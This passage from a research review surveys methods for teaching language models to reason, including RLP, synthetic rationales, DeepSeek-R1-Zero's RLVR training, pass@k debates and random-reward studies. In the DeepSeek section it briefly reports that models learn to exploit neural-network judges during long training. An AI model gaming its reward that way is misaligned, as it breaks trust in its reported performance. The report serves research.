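They also ran RPT on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which avoids the objection that RPT started from a reasoning model. With competition mathematics as the text, RPT raised the mathematics average from 36.0% to 47.5%, close to RLP's 49.6%. On Nemotron-CrossThink, with rewards at about the same number of positions for both methods, RPT reached only 36.7%, while RLP reached 46.0%. Although RLP's developers ran this test of a rival method, the second gap is large and fits the idea that partial credit matters most when rewards are few.

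### New reasoning, or better use of what was there

The largest gain came from Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, an NVIDIA model with 12 billion parameters. Hatamizadeh and colleagues took a checkpoint trained on 19.8 trillion tokens, applied RLP for 250 million more, and compared it with a version given ordinary training up to 20 trillion. The overall average was 42.81% without RLP and 61.32% with it.

The model scored 54.1% on MMLU without RLP and 78.8% with it. MMLU tests knowledge at least as much as reasoning, and the model can't have learned that much from so little text. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the model without RLP scored 25.3%, about what guessing would get. Most likely it already had much of the knowledge these tests require but was bad at using it in their format.

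Mathematics scores improved less, from 61.4% to 65.3%, and not on every test. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, accuracy was 70.63% without RLP and 57.19% with it. After the same later training, the model without RLP scored 62.19% and the model with RLP scored 75.00%. These swings are hard to interpret because each problem is worth 2.5 points.

Later training also closed most of the overall gap, from 18.5 points to 2.8. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, RLP's lead over ordinary training halved, from 5.2 points to 2.6. Standard training would therefore have produced most of RLP's gains anyway. The remaining two or three points are the part of the lead most likely to reflect better reasoning, but they don't appear on every measure. The 12-billion-parameter model finished two points lower with RLP than without it on sampled answers to the science and knowledge questions.

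The kind and amount of text made little difference. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained the small Qwen model on each of six kinds of text, from academic papers to competition mathematics, and the overall averages fell between 41.4% and 43.4%. A billion tokens of mixed text gave 40.9%, no better than 170 million tokens of any one kind. If the model were learning new methods from its training, the kind and amount of text should have mattered more.

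The length of the thoughts, by contrast, had a large effect. With a limit of 64 tokens, RLP reduced the overall average from the untrained model's 34.0% to 11.5%, and GSM8K accuracy fell from 54.2% to 2.8%. The average was 24.7% with 512 tokens and 42.2% with 2,048. In the short runs, the model probably learned to stop before it had written out a solution, rather than forgetting its arithmetic. RLP seems to strongly affect how a model writes its answers, and the long runs may have helped partly by teaching it to write out complete solutions.

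RLP raised the GSM8K score of a much earlier Nemotron checkpoint, pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, from 29.6% to 81.4%. But the checkpoint's MMLU score rose only from 11.6% to 13.1%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Many of its answers must have been in a form that the test couldn't score. The same problem may have lowered its initial GSM8K score, which would exaggerate the gain. This run also had no control with ordinary training.

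Hatamizadeh and colleagues report only the accuracy of single attempts. Pass@k with many attempts would help show whether RLP gave the model new abilities or made it better at using those it already had. On MATH-500, RLP raised the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score by 10 points, and ordinary training raised it by 9. Karan and Du had gained 13 points with a larger Qwen model just by lowering the temperature. RLP could still have added some new ability, but better use of existing ability can explain most of the gain.

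### Thoughts written into the text in advance

A model that writes 16 long thoughts to predict one token learns slowly. It is much simpler to write the missing thoughts once, insert them into the documents and train in the ordinary way, but this requires a source for the thoughts.

In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini, a commercial OpenAI model, wrote the first thoughts. It received the beginning of a web document and its continuation, and had to supply the background knowledge and derivations that connect them. Explaining a continuation it had been given was easier than predicting one, as with the hinted rationales in STaR. The model trained on these thoughts could then write new ones for itself and train again. Ruan and colleagues found that this helped a model learn more from a given amount of mathematical text, but Kim, Kotha and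 colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* that it did not lower the prediction error on that text.

Kim and colleagues did get a lower prediction error with a similar method. They trained models with 300 million parameters from scratch and reused only 200 million tokens of web text many times. In the version with rationales, they cut each document into equal pieces and had Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct explain how each piece follows from the text before it. Adding 32 rationales, averaging 424 tokens each, turns a document into a long "megadoc", and the rationales total about eleven times as much text as the original web pages.

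Kim and colleagues tested the models on new web text without rationales. The prediction error was 3.55 after training on web pages alone and about 3.34 after training with rationales. They estimate that a model trained on web pages alone would need 1.8 times as much text to do as well. But when Llama rewrote each document 32 times in the style of Wikipedia, with no added reasoning, the error fell to 3.41, so rewording accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. Megadocs also allowed longer training before the model began to overfit, or memorize its limited text, which explains why their advantage grew as Kim and colleagues added more generated text.

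A small model trained on Llama's explanations may improve only because it absorbs Llama's knowledge. Kim and colleagues take this objection seriously, especially for the rationales, but give three reasons to doubt that it explains everything. A student model five times larger gained more from the same generated text, whereas one might expect the gains to shrink as the student catches up with its teacher. In earlier work, models improved by training on text they had generated themselves. In computer vision, blurring an image makes it a useful extra training example, although blurring adds no knowledge. These are fair reasons for optimism about rewording, but they are weaker for rationales, because the larger student still had only about 1.5 billion parameters and 200 million tokens of real text, so it could still learn a great deal from Llama's output.

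In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta (2026) used a stronger model as a teacher. The teacher, gpt-oss-120b, is an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters. It inserted thoughts into web pages and mathematical text, and the researchers trained Llama-3-8B on the result. They chose Llama-3-8B because it had not been through mid-training. In a second stage, Llama wrote its own thoughts and continued the text. The teacher then compared the continuation with the original and gave a reward of 1 if the two were close enough. This avoids RPT's problem with "examples" and "steps", but the reward depends on the teacher as well as the original text.

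Each score below is an average over five sets of mathematics and science questions. The training runs in the second and third rows used the same number of tokens, and the run in the last row used slightly more.

| Mid-training of Llama-3-8B | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 12.0% |
| Original text | 10.0% | 16.5% |
| Text with the teacher's thoughts | 22.2% | 34.8% |
| The same, then rewards for its own thoughts | 33.9% | 38.4% |

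Adding the teacher's thoughts doubled the score after RLVR, compared with training on the original text. Rewarding Llama's own thoughts added another 3.6 points. So most of the lasting benefit came from distilling a reasoning model through annotated web pages. Llama's initial score of 1.2% on GSM8K suggests it was failing to answer in a usable form, so some of the later gains reflect learning how to respond.

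The method barely improved Qwen3-8B-Base. Tan and colleagues' published averages for this model don't match its individual scores. Recalculated from those scores, the average was 59.0% at the start, 42.9% after training on the teacher's thoughts and 59.5% after the rewards. Training on the original text also lowered the average, to 47.4%. Qwen's pretraining text probably already contained reasoning of this kind, as its behaviour with chat templates suggests. If so, Qwen had less to learn from the teacher's thoughts than Llama did.

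Que, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *REER-PT*, add at most one thought, in the form of an explanatory note, per thousand tokens. Their method selects sentences that a model predicts poorly, and an annotation model then discards those that nobody could infer from the context, such as ones that introduce arbitrary names or dates. For each remaining sentence, the annotation model writes several notes, usually of 500 to 1,000 words. In one example, the note explains how a passage about insulin and glucagon connects to the discussion of the liver that follows. A filter removes notes that give away the text to come. The annotation model then rewrites each remaining note piece by piece, keeping a new version only if it makes the following text easier to predict. The method drops notes that don't help at all.

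Que and colleagues trained two models with 680 million parameters each from scratch, one on about 523 billion tokens and the other on the same text plus 19 billion tokens of notes. The notes raised scores on all 11 tests of knowledge and reasoning, by 0.4 to 2.1 points. They lowered scores on all three programming tests, by 1.8 to 2.7 points, apparently because the model learned from notes in the middle of program files to mix explanations into its code. The average gain over all 14 tests was 0.4 points. With one training run of each kind, an effect this small is hard to distinguish from chance.

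Even the model without notes solved 34% of the problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. That is a high score for such a small model, so its general training text probably included many worked solutions. Que and colleagues do not name the annotation model, so we cannot judge how much outside knowledge the notes added.

### Which methods started without rationales

The table compares the methods whose starting point and controls are clearest.

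| Method | Source of the thoughts | What a thought has to achieve | Model before training | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPT | The model itself | The exact next token | Distilled reasoning model, 14B | Ordinary training on the same text |
| RLP | The model itself | A higher probability for the next token | Base models, 1.7B to 14B | Ordinary training with equal text or equal compute |
| Megadocs | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Nothing; all thoughts are kept | Untrained, 300M | Original and reworded text |
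| Thinking mid-training | gpt-oss-120b, then the model itself | In the second stage, a continuation close to the original | Base models, 8B | An equal amount of original text |
| REER-PT | An unnamed annotation model | Text that is easier to predict | Untrained, 680M | The same text without notes |

RLP comes closest to learning from text without worked examples, because the model writes its own thoughts and isn't fine-tuned on rationales first. But the models it starts from had already seen rationales in pretraining. Even the early Nemotron checkpoint had been trained on 4 trillion tokens, which must include many worked solutions, and the same is probably true of Qwen3. RLP also starts by instructing the model to think between two markers and then continue the text, and a base model can follow that instruction only if its pretraining has prepared it to.

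Related methods don't fill the gap. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for recovering the next stretch of text instead of a single token, but first fine-tunes it to follow instructions. PretrainZero, as Que and colleagues briefly describe it, trains a model to find informative hidden pieces of text and reconstruct them, with no outside labels. *LoopRPT* (2026) adapts RPT to models that reason by repeatedly refining their internal state, without writing words. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes its method as reinforcement learning in "pre-train space", which can mislead because the method trains on mathematics problems with checked answers.

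The two methods in the table that started from untrained models both relied on thoughts written by another model. In two others, the model wrote all its own thoughts, but it had already had extensive pretraining. None of the five methods was used to train a model with more than 14 billion parameters, which is far below frontier scale. Frontier developers publish little about their training and may have tried something similar, but there is no public evidence on how well rewarding thoughts on ordinary text works for their largest models.

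## Learning to reason from right and wrong answers alone

An answer key gives a much clearer training signal than the next words of a web page. In January 2025, DeepSeek showed how much a large base model could learn from that signal when it released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it had trained by RLVR without first fine-tuning it on any example rationales.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), later published in *Nature*, describes training a model on problems from mathematics, programming and logic. DeepSeek used fixed rules to check final answers and ran programs against test cases. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another, equally weighted, for writing its reasoning between two markers before it answered. DeepSeek chose not to have a neural network judge the reasoning because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges during long training.

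For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts. An algorithm called GRPO compared each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. Suppose every attempt follows the format and 4 of the 16 are correct. Each correct attempt gets an $A_i$ of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, it gets 3.87 and the others get −0.26 each. GRPO therefore also learns from wrong attempts, which STaR discards. But when all 16 are wrong, none differs from the average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

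DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps with 32 questions each, which comes to about 5.3 million attempts. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% with a majority vote. Both trained scores are well above the average for human competitors. (An earlier figure of 71.0% for single attempts appears in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025).)

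The responses also grew much longer during training, reaching thousands of tokens. DeepSeek attributes this entirely to the model's own adaptation. The reward did not directly favour length, but DeepSeek did intervene once, doubling the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200. Accuracy and length both jumped at that point, presumably because some attempts had been reaching the old limit.

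R1-Zero's prompt required the model to reason before answering, and the format reward enforced this. The result is therefore evidence that a model can learn which reasoning leads to correct answers, but not that the model would have reasoned first without being asked.

DeepSeek highlights a moment when a partly trained version of its model interrupted its work on an equation with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." The model's use of "wait" rose suddenly around then, which DeepSeek describes as self-evolution. But Kou and colleagues found that the word usually comes from earlier training on reasoning traces. This makes DeepSeek's interpretation doubtful, and makes it important to know what the base model had already read.

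In the supplement to its *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek describes what its base model had seen before reinforcement learning. It pretrained the model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 14.8 trillion tokens and did not deliberately add any machine-written text. But some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. It also says that the mathematics and code in the data exposed the model to many reasoning traces. According to DeepSeek, this exposure let the model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning then identified and strengthened the good ones.

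R1-Zero shows that a model can learn to reason without anyone supplying rationales between pretraining and reinforcement learning. But its pretraining text already contained rationales, and DeepSeek's explanation suggests that the model needed them.

DeepSeek also argues that human solutions can hold a model back, because they often leave out checking and rethinking. The scores are not enough to tell whether this is right. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with several thousand worked examples and further stages, scored 79.8% on the AIME, only two points above R1-Zero. DeepSeek added the examples mainly to fix R1-Zero's hard-to-read responses, which sometimes mixed English and Chinese. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* reports that worked examples made a bigger difference to small models, which learned more from imitating R1's solutions than from the same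 kind of reinforcement learning.

### How early in pretraining it works

R1-Zero started from a fully pretrained base model with 671 billion parameters. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, by Bansal, Mohri, Qin and colleagues at Harvard, tests how much pretraining a model needs before rewards for correct answers start to work. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints. They trained each checkpoint in several ways. Direct RL used only questions and final answers, SFT used one worked solution per question, and the standard pipeline used SFT followed by RL on the same questions.

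Direct RL raised the GSM8K score of an early checkpoint from about 2% to about 18%. The checkpoint had been pretrained on 4 billion tokens, a fifth of the amount usually recommended for a model of this size. Its prompt included eight worked examples before RL and none afterwards, so the improvement isn't due to a more helpful prompt. From 10 billion tokens of pretraining onwards, direct RL beat SFT on single attempts and matched the standard pipeline.

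The 18% is a favourable result because Bansal and colleagues report it from runs that worked, while some runs on checkpoints trained on fewer than 10 billion tokens failed. At 4 billion tokens, they show one successful run and one failed run that differed only in their random seed. Both earned almost the same rewards on the training questions, but on new questions the failed run earned little more than the small reward for correct formatting. It may have learned the answers to the training questions rather than a method for solving them.

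Direct RL on final answers could replace SFT on one worked solution per question. But the training set has an average of 23 solutions per question, and SFT on all of them beat direct RL when the model had 8 or 32 attempts. Adding RL after that SFT gave the best single-attempt accuracy.

Direct RL did less well on the competition problems in MATH, where it trailed the standard pipeline throughout pretraining. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. A model with 4 billion parameters started from higher scores but gained no more from RL than the small one had. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to the small model's pretraining made RL's gains much larger, and direct RL then matched SFT. Pretraining compute grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so the small model with the extra text needed less than a third of the larger model's compute.

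The extra text included 898 million tokens of conversational solutions to problems like those in MATH, and 241 million tokens of solutions written as programs. The original corpus, the Dolmino mix, already contained a lot of mathematics. Reinforcement learning without worked examples therefore worked best on a model that had seen many such examples in pretraining.

Direct RL had one clear advantage over imitation (SFT). It left scores almost unchanged on six tests unrelated to mathematics, while SFT lowered them by 4 to 8 points on average.

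### The first correct attempt

In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, the model's accuracy before RL was a good guide to its accuracy afterwards, which makes sense if training can only strengthen what the model already sometimes does. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues tested this idea in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), using an artificial task in which they rewarded models only for producing a particular film quotation about a box of chocolates.

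| Model | Produced the quotation before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The largest model learned nothing because it never produced the quotation and so never received a reward. Extra training on the quotation solved this problem, including for the smaller models. With that training, Qwen2-1.5B produced the quotation 8% of the time before RL and 92.5% after.

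Clay and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem. Its success rate rose from 4% to 10% when only the final answer was rewarded, and to 92% with partial credit for reaching any of five intermediate results. They conclude that reinforcement learning can teach rare behaviour if the reward is detailed enough. That is probably right, but another language model awarded the partial credit using a list of steps from the correct solution, so the reward contained much of a worked example. The model was also tested on the same problem it was trained on, so the result doesn't show that it learned anything it could use on other problems.

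More attempts per question don't seem to be a good substitute for a better starting point. Bansal and colleagues compared 5 attempts per question with 64, including on questions that their model rarely solved. Final accuracy was about the same, but 5 attempts used much less compute.

A rare success can also do harm if it comes from bad reasoning. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes a geometry problem on which a model wrote only the answer, 40, and earned the full reward. GRPO reinforces a lone success especially strongly, as the 3.87 in the earlier example shows. When the researchers trained small Qwen models on problems of different difficulty, medium problems helped most, and leaving out the hardest ones worked better than using the full set. Training only on some hard problems made a model less accurate than it was before training.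 These results agree with the graph-traversal theorem, in which a model learns from short problems but not from long ones. The geometry example adds a second reason to leave out the hardest problems, which is that they can reward lucky guesses.

### Does training teach the model anything new?

Researchers largely agree that RLVR raises accuracy on a single attempt, but they disagree about whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model couldn't. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), by Yang Yue and colleagues, is the best-known case for sharpening. They found that trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but base models caught up as the number of attempts grew, and often overtook them. They concluded that RLVR mostly makes the base model's existing solutions easier to find.

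Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reproduced this pattern but drew a different conclusion in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems and measured pass@k with up to 256 attempts.

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, base model | 64.5% | 83.8% | 90.8% | 94.0% | 96.2% |
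| MATH-500, after GRPO | 77.5% | 84.6% | 88.3% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| AIME 2025, base model | 7.4% | 16.0% | 26.4% | 36.9% | 53.3% |
| AIME 2025, after GRPO | 10.8% | 19.1% | 26.3% | 36.2% | 46.7% |

The curves cross at about 4 to 8 attempts on MATH-500 and at about 16 on the AIME. (The final AIME gap is only two problems, since the test has 30.)

Both changes can happen together. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves one 30% of the time and the other 2% of the time. If training changes these rates to 90% and 0%, average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only one.

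Chen and colleagues blame this loss on training for too long on problems the model can already solve. Their model made 8 attempts at each training problem. If one of the 8 is correct, the model can probably solve the problem within 256 attempts, so further practice on it can't raise pass@256. The practice still makes the model's most likely solutions even more likely, and rarer ones disappear. Between the 5th and the 20th pass through the training set, average single-attempt accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

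A falling average can hide gains on particular problems, so Chen and colleagues looked at 265 test problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. After two passes through the training set, the model solved 70 of them at least once. By the 20th pass it solved only 38, and it no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

Luck could explain many of the gains. Of the 70 newly solved problems, 43 had a single correct attempt out of 256. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has a 28% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so the base model could probably have solved some of these problems with another 256 attempts. If training had changed nothing, luck would produce about as many gains as losses, but at the end of training losses were four times as common. Only 3 of the gains had five or more correct attempts, compared with 32 of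 the losses. Chen and colleagues therefore showed clearly that the model lost solutions, but have much weaker evidence that it found new ones.

Their better evidence comes from updating the model only on problems where all 8 attempts had failed, which raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. A model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from such problems, so they used a rule that makes every wrong attempt less likely. A refined version of this method matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks, but three of the four differences were less than half a point, and the fourth amounted to three AIME problems in a single training run. Training can therefore avoid losing solutions the base model could already find, but any expansion beyond them looks small.

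Bansal and colleagues got a more optimistic result from their early checkpoints. Direct RL raised GSM8K accuracy with both 1 and 32 attempts. Accuracy with 32 attempts fell during RL only if SFT had come first. They infer that SFT causes the sharpening, because the model has already seen solutions to the same questions and so explores less.

That can't be the whole explanation, since Chen and colleagues saw sharpening without doing any SFT themselves. Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining may have included enough worked solutions to make it behave like a fine-tuned model. The studies also differ in the number of attempts they allowed. Suppose a checkpoint solves a problem 1% of the time and training raises this to 10%. Pass@32 then rises from 28% to 97%, which looks like expansion. But with 256 attempts, the checkpoint would solve the problem 92% of the time even before training. Bansal and colleagues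 tested no more than 32 attempts, so some of what they call expansion may be sharpening of rare solutions.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, argue that RLVR sharpens abilities a model already has, but their own pass@k results don't show the usual loss at high k. They followed OLMo-2-1B-Instruct through 13 checkpoints of RLVR on GSM8K. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a gain of only three problems out of the 128 used for that test. The high initial pass@256 shows that the model could already reach nearly all the answers, though with 256 attempts some would be lucky. The first checkpoint was taken after SFT and 200 steps of RLVR, so the study can't show what reinforcement learning adds to a base model.

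Bangera and Gupta also planted arithmetic errors in the model's solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from its internal activity. The classifiers did about equally well at every checkpoint, which suggests that RLVR didn't change how the model represents these errors. This supports the sharpening view for small gains on easy arithmetic, but a 3-point improvement may be too small to require new internal mechanisms.

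A few worked examples may be enough to get past the limit. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used 256 attempts per problem to find the edge of what each of five models could solve. A stronger model then wrote solutions to 20 problems near that edge, and Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the weaker model on these solutions before applying GRPO. After three rounds, average pass@256 had risen by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

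Sixty solutions can't have covered much mathematics, but they may have taught a more varied way of searching, because the teacher had instructions to reflect on its work and explore several approaches. Most of the five starting models had also already had instruction or reasoning training. Still, the result suggests that a very small number of rationales can help teach something that models don't learn from answers alone.

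### What pass@k can't settle

Pass@k can show that a base model already finds a solution, but it can't prove that a solution is absent. Even after 256 failures, the true success rate could easily be as high as 1%. Whether a later success counts as "new" therefore depends on the number of attempts chosen, and a larger number will reclassify some examples of expansion as sharpening.

The measure also counts correct answers regardless of the reasoning behind them. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would hit the right one within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Real guesses are better than random because models can often rule out most numbers. Base models produce more varied answers, so luck probably helps them more at large $k$, which would make the evidence for sharpening look stronger than it is. Checking the reasoning in the rare correct attempts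 would help separate luck from ability.

The distinction also matters less in practice than the dispute suggests. If training raises the success rate on a problem from one in a thousand to one in two, the model has gained no new ability by the pass@k standard. But a user without an answer key can't pick the one correct solution out of a thousand, and a task with ten such steps would be hopeless without the training. Sharpening can therefore make a model much more useful, though the gains will stop once the model reliably solves every problem it could already solve occasionally.

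### Random rewards and the trouble with Qwen

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues found that Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers, which raised doubts about whether rewarding right answers matters at all. According to Clay and colleagues' description of the study, other model families did not consistently improve this way. Qwen2.5-Math also began to reason in code more often, which suggests that training brought out a habit the model already had.

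Random rewards contain no information about which attempt is correct. On average they don't favour common responses either, because a common response is penalized as often as it is rewarded. Any lasting effect has to come from how the algorithm works. For example, GRPO limits how far each update can change a response's probability, and the model can lose rare responses by chance and never sample them again. If the most common response is usually right, a model whose responses become less varied will score higher.

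Clay and colleagues tested whether the choice of prompts matters by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on either 100 mathematics problems or 10,000 varied chat prompts. Its mathematics scores rose after training on the problems, but after training on the chat prompts they barely improved on one test and fell on another. They conclude that random rewards help only when training is narrow and the model already tends to be right. But the two sets differ in size as well as subject, so the benefit could have come from repeating the same 100 problems many times.

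Their experiment with OLMo 3 fits the explanation less well. When they trained a fine-tuned version with random rewards on 100 mathematics problems, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 86% to about 32%. If random rewards only strengthened a model's usual answers, a model that is right 86% of the time should have improved. Either some other property of Qwen matters, or the training damaged OLMo in a way the explanation doesn't cover.

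Formatting could account for part of Qwen's improvement. Chen and colleagues found that the Qwen base model scored higher when they accepted a correct answer in any box in its output, rather than only in the usual place. They think part of the gain from short RLVR runs comes from practice in presenting answers. Almost any training that makes a model's output more regular could produce such gains, even with meaningless rewards.

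Another suspicion is contamination, where Qwen's training text included the test problems and their answers. Training that made the model's answers less varied could then bring out memorized ones, and the gain would look like reasoning. Outsiders can't check the training text, but they can test the model on problems written after its release. On AIME 2025, which is newer than Qwen2.5-Math, GRPO with correct rewards raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 3.4 points, compared with 13 points on the older MATH-500. The smaller gain is consistent with contamination but doesn't prove it, because the AIME is also much harder.

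These problems make results from Qwen alone weak evidence that a model has learned to reason from answers. Most of the pass@k studies above, including Chen and colleagues' main experiments, used Qwen models. But the problems don't undermine RLVR in general, because DeepSeek used its own base model, and Bansal and colleagues used a model they had pretrained themselves on openly available data. It would help if future studies also trained the same model with random rewards and counted only the improvement beyond that.

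### Reference answers without a checker

RLVR needs a rule that can check whether an answer is right, which limits it to subjects like mathematics and programming. An essay question may have a good reference answer, but a correct response won't match it word for word. In *Native Reasoning Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed the need for such a rule by rewarding reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable. Their method, Native Reasoning Training, resembles RLP, but the model predicts the answer to a question instead of the next token of a document.

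The model reads a question $x$ and writes a rationale $z$. It then receives the reference answer one token at a time, and its probability for each token $y_i$ is

$$c_i = \pi(y_i \mid x, z, y_{<i})$$

The reward combines these probabilities. A simple average works poorly, because most tokens in an answer are easy and can hide the effect on the hard ones. Suppose an answer has three tokens, which the model predicts with probabilities of 95%, 95% and 10% if it writes nothing useful. A good rationale might change these to 80%, 80% and 30%. The average falls from 0.67 to 0.63, although the model now does much better on the token that required thought. Wang and colleagues therefore weight each token by how hard it was to predict without a rationale:

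$$R = \sum_i w_i c_i, \qquad w_i = -\ln c_i^{\text{base}}$$

With these weights, the reward in the example rises from 0.33 to 0.77. The method then subtracts the reward for writing no rationale and sets any negative result to zero before comparing rationales. If every rationale makes the answer less likely, none is reinforced, whereas Quiet-STaR and RLP can reinforce the least harmful one.

Wang and colleagues trained three base models on 200,000 questions and answers from a general instruction dataset. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same data with SFT.

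| Accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | Llama-3.1-8B, weighted reward | Mistral-7B, SFT | Mistral-7B, weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 29.0% | 76.0% | 30.0% | 63.7% |
| MATH | 17.8% | 30.7% | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 36.7% | 52.2% | 28.6% | 30.6% |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 30.3% | 31.0% | 23.7% | 20.0% |

The models improved most on questions that need several steps and hardly at all on factual recall, as one would expect if they had learned to reason and not just to answer more confidently. None of them is a Qwen model. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained less, rising from 31.7% to 49.3% on GSM8K.

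The training data weakens the claim that the models learned without worked examples. Wang and colleagues say the dataset has no expert-written reasoning traces, but the answers to mathematics questions in instruction datasets often include the working. Their method trains the model directly on the reference answer's tokens, weighting some more than others. If those tokens include the working, the model is partly learning from a worked example.

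RLPR, a rival method in the same study, gives another reason for caution. It uses the simple average as its reward. Its rationales soon became short and repetitive, and another language model judged them poor. Yet it raised Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score to 65.0%, achieving more than three quarters of the weighted reward's improvement over SFT. Much of the gain therefore doesn't seem to depend on good reasoning in the rationale, and may come from extra practice on the answers. Running the method on reference answers with all the working removed would show how much of the gain remains.

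## Controlled tests of whether learned reasoning transfers

A model trained on right and wrong answers may learn a method it can use elsewhere, or a routine that works only on the problems it practised. Public benchmarks are a poor way to find out which it learned, because outsiders rarely know how many similar problems the pretraining text contained. Several research groups have therefore built artificial tasks in which a program generates every problem, so they can choose which problems appear in training and which appear only in the test. An out-of-distribution test uses problems that differ from the training problems in a known way.

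Suppose a model has learned to add up the schools in a city. The mildest test of transfer changes only surface details, such as asking for the total number of animals in a zoo instead. A harder test makes the problem longer, so that ten quantities depend on each other instead of three. A test can also combine familiar steps in ways the training problems didn't. The most ambitious tests use a new domain, such as finding a bug in a program, which may have little in common with the training problems beyond the need to work backwards from a result. A model that can handle new names can still fail on longer problems, so a claim that reasoning "generalizes" is of little use without a list of which of these changes the model can handle.

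### Longer problems and new settings

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) tested the first two changes. The researchers trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch, using only generated word problems and their worked solutions. In part of one problem, Westhaven City has 3 public high schools, the same number of elementary schools and 2 medical schools, so the model must calculate 3 + 3 = 6 and then 6 + 2 = 8. The researchers measured a problem's length by the number of such operations. The generator can also present the same calculation as a story about a zoo or a film festival.

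The grading is unusually strict. A program accepts a written solution only if every intermediate step and the answer are right. This removes the lucky guesses that make pass@k hard to interpret on tests like the AIME.

Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts at each problem, it could solve nearly all problems of that length, some with 11 to 14 operations and almost none with 15 to 20. They then applied reinforcement learning with 200,000 problems from one of four ranges of difficulty. On problems of the lengths seen in pretraining, this raised accuracy on a single attempt but never pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts. When the reinforcement learning problems had 11 to 14 operations, pass@128 rose by up to 42% on problems longer than those in pretraining. It rose even on problems with 15 to 20 operations,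 which had appeared in neither stage of training. These gains disappeared when the reinforcement learning problems were already easy for the model or much too hard.

This fits the earlier results on GRPO, which learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. Zhang and colleagues also think it explains the dispute over sharpening, since the studies that found only sharpening mostly used mathematics and code that pretraining had covered well. They are probably partly right, but this is hard to check on real mathematics because real problems don't come with an operation count that marks where a model's ability ends.

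In the test of new settings, pretraining included long problems in one setting but only two-operation problems in another. Reinforcement learning then used problems with up to 20 operations, split equally between the two settings. If the second setting was absent from pretraining or made up only 0.1% of it, the model did not learn to solve longer problems there. At 1%, it could learn to solve even the longest ones, although it had never seen a worked solution to a long problem in that setting.

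One per cent of a 10-billion-token pretraining run is still roughly 100 million tokens of very simple problems. The model also practised the long problems during reinforcement learning. So the experiment identifies what a model needs before it can learn in a new setting, but it doesn't show that skill in one setting carries over to another without practice.

Worked solutions were still useful after pretraining. Zhang and colleagues split a fixed compute budget between reinforcement learning and mid-training on solutions to problems of 11 to 14 operations. This beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Since the pretraining data consisted entirely of problems with solutions, the study is about how far rewards can extend reasoning steps that a model first learned by imitation.

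### New combinations of known steps

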